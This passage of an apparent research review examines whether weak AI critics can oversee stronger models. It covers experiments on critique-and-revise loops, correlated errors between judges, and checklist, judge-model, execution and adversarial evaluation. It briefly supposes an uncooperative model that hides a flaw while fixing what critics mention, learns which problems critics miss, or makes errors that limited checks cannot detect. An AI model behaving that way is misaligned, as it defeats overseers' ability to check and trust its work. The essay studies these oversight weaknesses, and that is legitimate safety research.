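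In the first experiment, a strong model answered a question, a weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) critiqued Phi-4 (14 billion) on the Diamond subset of GPQA and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME competition problems. The researchers repeated the sequence up to 16 times per question and counted it as solved if any final answer was right.

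| Test | Strong model alone, 1 answer | With critique, 1 sequence | Strong model alone, 16 answers | With critique, 8 sequences | With critique, 16 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The strong models did better with critiques on all three tests when the number of sequences equalled the number of answers. But the gain on AIME was two problems out of 60, with either one sequence or 16, and the gain on GPQA with one sequence was only about three questions.

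Each sequence also takes two outputs from the strong model and one from the weak model. Eight sequences therefore use as many strong-model outputs as 16 answers without critique, plus eight weak-model outputs. In this fairer comparison, critiques still help a great deal on IFEval and slightly on GPQA, but do slightly worse than extra answers on AIME. With fewer outputs, critiques do worse on GPQA. Two answers without critique solved 62.1% of the questions, while one sequence, which also uses two strong-model outputs, solved 52.0%.

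Jin and colleagues did not report direct revision, so some of the IFEval gain may come from giving the strong model a second look at the instructions. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. For each question, they used a single critique to revise all 16 answers, even though it had not been written about most of them. They tried a *best*, a *worst* and a random critique. Where possible, the best was one that had corrected a wrong answer, and the worst was one that had made a right answer wrong.

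| Critique used for the 16 revisions | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 first answers) | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Worst | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Each answer's own critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On IFEval, revising with a random critique about the same question gained nearly 11 points, compared with 13 for revising with the answer's own critique. The random critiques may have contained useful general advice, but very little of the gain depended on the critic finding what was wrong with a particular answer. On GPQA, a critique's content mattered more, and the worst critiques eliminated the benefit of revising.

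The small lead of the best critiques over each answer's own critique is probably luck. When none of the original 16 revisions was right, there was no successful critique to choose, so every extra question solved in the "best" condition was solved with a critique that had not been successful. The results with a single sequence also look noisy. With only one critique to choose from, the best, worst and random conditions should be identical, but their IFEval scores range from 68.3% to 73.8%.

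Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a smaller pair of Qwen models, the strong model's average accuracy on 121 held-out GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%. The higher figures are the best results from any point in training, and by the last round the GPQA score had fallen to 39.3%.

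The training kept a critique from the weak model only if the critique looked relevant and the revised answer matched the known correct answer. A weak overseer could not apply this filter to a problem nobody has solved, and the worst critiques on GPQA show that the filter matters.

### Helping with a revision and deciding whether to accept it

The argument for weak critics is still serious. Saunders and colleagues assumed that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, and Jin and colleagues go further, since their critic doesn't have to judge the answer at all. Similarly, someone who asks a specialist whether she has considered some complication may not understand her reply, but the question can still improve her work. If such advice is reliable enough, weak overseers could keep improving systems whose answers they could never have produced.

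Closed-loop evaluation only works if the reviser tries to improve the answer and is able to. A model that was hiding a flaw could correct whatever the critic mentioned and leave the flaw in place. It might also learn from the critiques which problems the critic tends to miss. Jin and colleagues' strong models had no reason to do either, nor did the models in the other closed-loop experiments, so a high score in these experiments does not measure how useful the critic would be against an uncooperative model.

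Even with a cooperative reviser, the overseer must still decide whether to accept the final answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. One critic offers general advice that raises this to 70, but the advice doesn't show which answers are still wrong, so an overseer who accepts everything accepts 30 wrong answers. A second critic never improves an answer, but it objects to 30 of the 40 wrong ones and 5 of the 60 right ones. An overseer who follows its objections accepts 65 answers, of which only 10 are wrong. A closed-loop test would rank the first critic higher, even though the second would be much safer for someone deciding which code to run on a bank's servers.

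Which critic is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If errors do little harm and somebody will notice them later, as is often the case when a model drafts text for a person to edit, ten extra right answers may be more useful than a warning. If a single bad answer could do serious damage, the decision to accept or reject matters more. The results from Recchia and colleagues also show that help with improving answers does not easily carry over to deciding whether to accept them. The freelancers received sensible suggestions about what to check, much like the general advice a weak critic might give a strong model, but their decisions did not improve.

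A weak critic's advice could still help an overseer indirectly. If an answer changes whenever the critic raises a reasonable doubt, the overseer has some reason to distrust it. Recchia and colleagues' participants had some success using contradictions this way. But Zhou and colleagues found that strong models often reason consistently from an early mistake. Models that revise too readily also abandon right answers. An answer that survives several challenges may be correct, or the model that wrote it and the critic may share a misunderstanding.

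### Errors that the critic and the author share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or an architecture, and when they were more accurate. The link with accuracy is the most worrying for oversight, because a stronger critic may make mistakes more like those of the model it critiques.

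Suppose the author and the critic would each get 20% of problems wrong. If their errors are independent, the critic will also be wrong on 20% of the problems the author gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, it will be wrong on 37% of them. The critic's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but the critic can recognise fewer of the author's mistakes when their errors are correlated.

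The value of 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who found it on average between pairs in a group of ten model judges. Adding more judges is an obvious way to get a more reliable verdict, but shared errors limit how much it helps. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

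effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges are therefore worth 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent ones, which matches the researchers' estimate. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

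Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's high-confidence errors. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human raters who supplied the labels sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions. The study could not distinguish these cases from genuine shared mistakes.

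At OpenAI, Codex and the code reviewer use the same underlying model. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But these figures leave out mistakes that the model fails to recognise both when writing and when reviewing, because it doesn't comment on them.

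Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs that earlier reviews had found and people had confirmed. It consistently found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's code, and the difference grew when the reviewer had less time to think. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and Codex would produce this pattern, but Codex's remaining bugs may also be subtler. This test, too, leaves out bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed.

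Errors shared by the critic and the author harm acceptance decisions more than revisions. A critic that shares the author's misunderstanding may still suggest checking a special case, and the author may then find the mistake. But if the same critic has to accept or reject the answer, it will probably accept it.

People make different mistakes from models, which is one reason to keep people involved. In Jain and colleagues' study, combining people and AI worked because people did better on the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. Critiques could reduce this advantage by drawing everyone's attention to the same points. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's four original reviewers, who had written their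 own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

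## Tasks without an answer key

Most closed-loop experiments so far have relied on an answer key, which usually doesn't exist for a new proof, a legal opinion or a large program. Testers need a substitute to tell whether a critique improved such work, and each substitute can fail in a different way.

| Substitute | How it scores a correction | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Counts the requirements that the new answer meets | The list may leave out something important |
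| Judge model | Rates the answer before and after correction | The judge may have biases, or share the critic's mistakes |
| Execution | Runs the result and checks what it does | Tests cover only what somebody thought to test |
| Adversarial criticism | Accepts the answer unless a critic can show that it is wrong | An error that no critic notices goes uncounted |

### Checklists

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. About a third of the problems are in maths, and others include essay questions from the California bar exam and South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1 decides which requirements an answer meets, and the answer passes only if it meets them all. This standard is strict, since an answer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would pass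 only 35% of the time.

Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In self-refinement, it received no feedback and could stop once it judged its answer satisfactory. In guided refinement, it was told which requirements its last answer had failed. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
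|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Self-refinement changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 points across all the models. DeepSeek-R1 barely reconsidered its answers, and its reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first attempt. Guidance helped every model, but LLaMA-3.1-405B reached only 64.9% with it, although Lee and colleagues write that large open-weight models reach near-perfect levels.

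Lee and colleagues then showed two models the whole checklist without giving feedback on their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final pass rate was 75.8%, which closes about 70% of the gap between self-refinement and guided refinement. They conclude that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The models may instead not have known what the examiners wanted. A model might reasonably leave out a point that the question never asked for, so the self-refinement scores may understate how well these models can criticise their own work.

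The guided scores may be inflated for a related reason. For most of the checklists, several models drafted the requirements from reference answers, and the researchers revised them. A requirement written this way can give away part of the answer, which may be why these revisers did so much better than the ones in *Feedback Friction*, where a filter hid the final answer.

Experts judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 requirements to be appropriate, but this does not show whether the lists were complete. A checklist based on a reference answer makes closed-loop tests possible for essays, but it is still a kind of answer key, because somebody has to know what a good essay would contain. Models can write checklists themselves, with less certain results. *Rubricon* (2026) measured how well such checklists aligned with ones written by experts, and found that two rounds of refinement raised average alignment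 by 17.6% over the selected first drafts.

Lee and colleagues also gave models only half of the checklist as feedback. The models fixed the problems they were told about but struggled with the rest. An overseer therefore can't count on even a cooperative reviser to find the faults a critic missed.

### Judge models

A judge model can score a correction without a reference answer. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, trained one model to generate roughly eight criteria for each answer to a reasoning problem. A second model took one criterion at a time, scored the answer from 0 to 5, explained the score, suggested a change and rewrote the answer. GPT-5 then scored the original and the rewritten answer on the same criterion. It rated 73.17% of the answers as improved, 20.11% as unchanged and 6.72% as worse.

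Random errors in GPT-5's scores could not produce this result on their own, because they would make roughly as many answers look worse as better, but a consistent bias could. GPT-5 also wrote the rewritten answers that CriticGen learned to imitate, so it may have given higher scores to answers in a style close to its own. Judges may also give higher scores to longer text. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 tended to score longer critiques higher, although it studied critiques of answers about images and did not test rewritten answers.

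GPT-5 did not rate every rewrite as an improvement. When Mistral-7B did the rewriting, GPT-5 rated 27.42% of the answers as worse. The answers whose scores stayed the same are weaker evidence that GPT-5 doesn't simply favor any change, because an answer that already has the top score cannot improve. Du and colleagues chose answers of every quality from 0 to 5. If the test answers were spread evenly across those scores, about 17% already had the top score, which would account for most of the unchanged scores. The many poor answers would also have been easier to improve than a strong model's work.

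Other models got similar results without CriticGen's training. Qwen2.5-7B, the model CriticGen was trained from, improved 69.49% of the answers, and Ministral-3-14B improved 73.79%. The training reduced the share of answers that got worse from 10.76% to 6.72%. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, a version trained only to rewrite improved 62.35% of the answers, and the full method improved 73.54%. The written critique therefore seems to help, but most of the improvement did not depend on it.

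Scoring one criterion at a time could also hide serious damage, because a rewrite that makes an argument clearer but changes a right answer to a wrong one still scores higher for clarity. Many of the questions were maths problems with known answers, so Du and colleagues could have measured how often this happened, but they report only the judge's ratings.

Researchers can test whether a judge rewards change for its own sake by giving it answers that have been reworded but not improved. Any rise in the scores would be bias. Kim and colleagues used mismatched critiques as a similar control for their judge-based score. If someone can write a trusted reference, giving it to the judge can also help, as it did in *CriticEval*.

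### Running the result

Testers can check a program by running it. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write interactive web pages, criticise them and correct them. When it criticises a page, the model reads the requirements and the code but never sees the page run. An automated browser then uses the corrected page and checks how it behaves, for example whether a poll hides its results until the user has voted.

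One part of the critic's reward is for correctly judging which requirements the page meets, and the other is for how much the page improves, averaged over three corrections. As in *Critique-RL*, training began with the first part alone and added the second later.

The researchers also trained a version that corrected its pages without a critique. The table compares the two versions, both based on Qwen3.5-9B, on two benchmarks scored out of 100.

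| Training | WebRise, first draft | WebRise, corrected | WebGen-Bench, first draft | WebGen-Bench, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a critic | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| With a critic | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that the learned critique adds value beyond a second attempt. The final scores support this, but most of the advantage was already in the first drafts. On WebGen-Bench, correction added 4.7 points with a critic and 4.1 without. On WebRise, it added only 2.4 points with a critic and 4.4 without. Better drafts leave less to correct, so the critiques may still have helped. But the main benefit may have been that learning to criticise pages made the model better at writing them, since the same model did both.

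Corrected pages scored higher when their critiques were longer, with the average WebRise score rising from 38.5 for the shortest critiques to 54.0 for the longest. Meng and colleagues call this link "descriptive rather than causal" because they did not control or randomise critique length. The scores also measure the finished pages rather than how much they improved, so the pages with long critiques may have been better to begin with.

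Someone has to decide what a page should do before running it can show whether it works. The researchers audited a sample of their training tasks for tests that ran successfully without checking the intended behaviour, and removed the faulty tasks they found. They also kept only tasks on which pages by three other models worked reasonably well, which removes broken tests but also tasks that were too hard for those models. On 300 sampled interactions, the automatic evaluator agreed with two human reviewers 88% and 90% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

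A page can also pass its final test after a bad critique. In one case, the critic wrongly reported that users could not select messages. The reviser made a harmless change and the page still worked, so the final test did not reveal the false alarm. Meng and colleagues could identify it because they had also tested the original page. In another case, two critiques gave the same verdict on every requirement, but only one found the fault that stopped users from signing a petition. Testing the page before and after correction therefore reveals much more about the critic than testing only the final version.

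### Letting critics attack the answer

Many mathematical arguments can't be checked by running them like a program, but a critic may still be able to point to a specific error. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use such criticism to compare models on problems that people may be unable to write or solve. They call an answer *critique-resilient* if no critic can produce an objection that survives checking within a fixed limit on effort. Each objection must include a *witness*, which is evidence that someone can check without following the whole answer, such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra.

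The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models can attack both, and one successful objection removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question. The question's author then accepts this answer or objects to it.
3. If there is an objection, the two models can debate it for up to five turns each.
4. Other models vote on the objection. If they disagree, a person decides.

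A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check. If the objection succeeds, the answer loses, so a model can't win by writing something that nobody understands.

In the last step, a human adjudicator sees the objection, its witness and the debate, and decides only whether the objection is sound. The adjudicators in the experiment had master's degrees or doctorates in maths or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on the work in total.

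Eight models wrote questions on 44 areas of maths, which gave 1,897 usable pairings of a question with a model that had to answer it. In 78 pairings, the model failed to answer. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The published totals imply that 593 of the objections succeeded. Only 44 cases went to a person.

The resulting ranking of the models as problem-solvers agreed well with their scores in three maths competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. This test was not very demanding, because four models scored at least 89% on AIME 2025 and the other four at most 20%. Almost any reasonable method would separate the two groups.

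Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with weak models, and the ranking hardly changed. The humans had settled only 44 of the 1,897 cases, so replacing them could not have changed the ranking much. Marro and colleagues still take the result as evidence that a weak overseer can judge disputes between stronger models.

The greater risk is in the answers that nobody disputed. About 98% of the answers that stood did so because one critic, the question's author, accepted them. People never reviewed these answers, so they could not catch errors the author missed.

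The method also can't give critics a separate score. If an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a mistake, and the outcome doesn't show which. Marro and colleagues therefore give each model one score for both writing hard questions and finding errors. They suggest disagreements between critics could help separate the two skills.

More direct evidence about critics comes from comparing the models' verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, including 95.3% of those by GPT-3.5, although it marked only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's own answers as right. This suggests that a weak model can criticise answers that it could not have written. But agreement with critiques does not show how many errors a critic missed, especially if it flagged only obvious ones.

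The approach assumes that a wrong answer contains an error that somebody can demonstrate from a short extract. This is often true in maths and programming, but less likely for a policy analysis that misleads by omission or a question on which experts reasonably disagree. Marro and colleagues warn against using the method in such fields. They also warn that it could give false assurance if models learned to make errors that a limited check would not detect.

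### When critics share a blind spot

Shared errors limit adversarial criticism, just as they limit panels of judges. Suppose a share *s* of wrong answers contain errors that none of the critics can see, and each critic independently misses a share *m* of the other errors. With *k* critics, the share of wrong answers that survive is

surviving share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*^*k*

If *s* is 10% and *m* is 20%, one critic lets through 28% of the wrong answers and five let through just over 10%. Adding more critics can't reduce this below 10%. Stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes, so *s* may become a larger share of the remaining errors even as the total falls.

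Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question, since if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.23%. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve.

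That may be right, but contradictions would be rare both if the frontier models were nearly always right and if they shared their errors. GPT-5.4 might share those errors too, although it could still notice when two answers differ. The comparison is therefore good at revealing mistakes that only one model makes, but it cannot show how common shared mistakes are.

Newer critics can re-examine old answers, which Marro and colleagues see as an advantage of their method. Newer critics will find some errors that earlier ones missed, but they may have the same blind spots, particularly if they learned from similar data. People could also fully check a random sample of the accepted answers, even if no critic had objected to them. If they found no errors in 100 answers, the true error rate would probably be below about 3%. But they could do this only for answers they were able to check, and shared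 errors may be more common among the rest.
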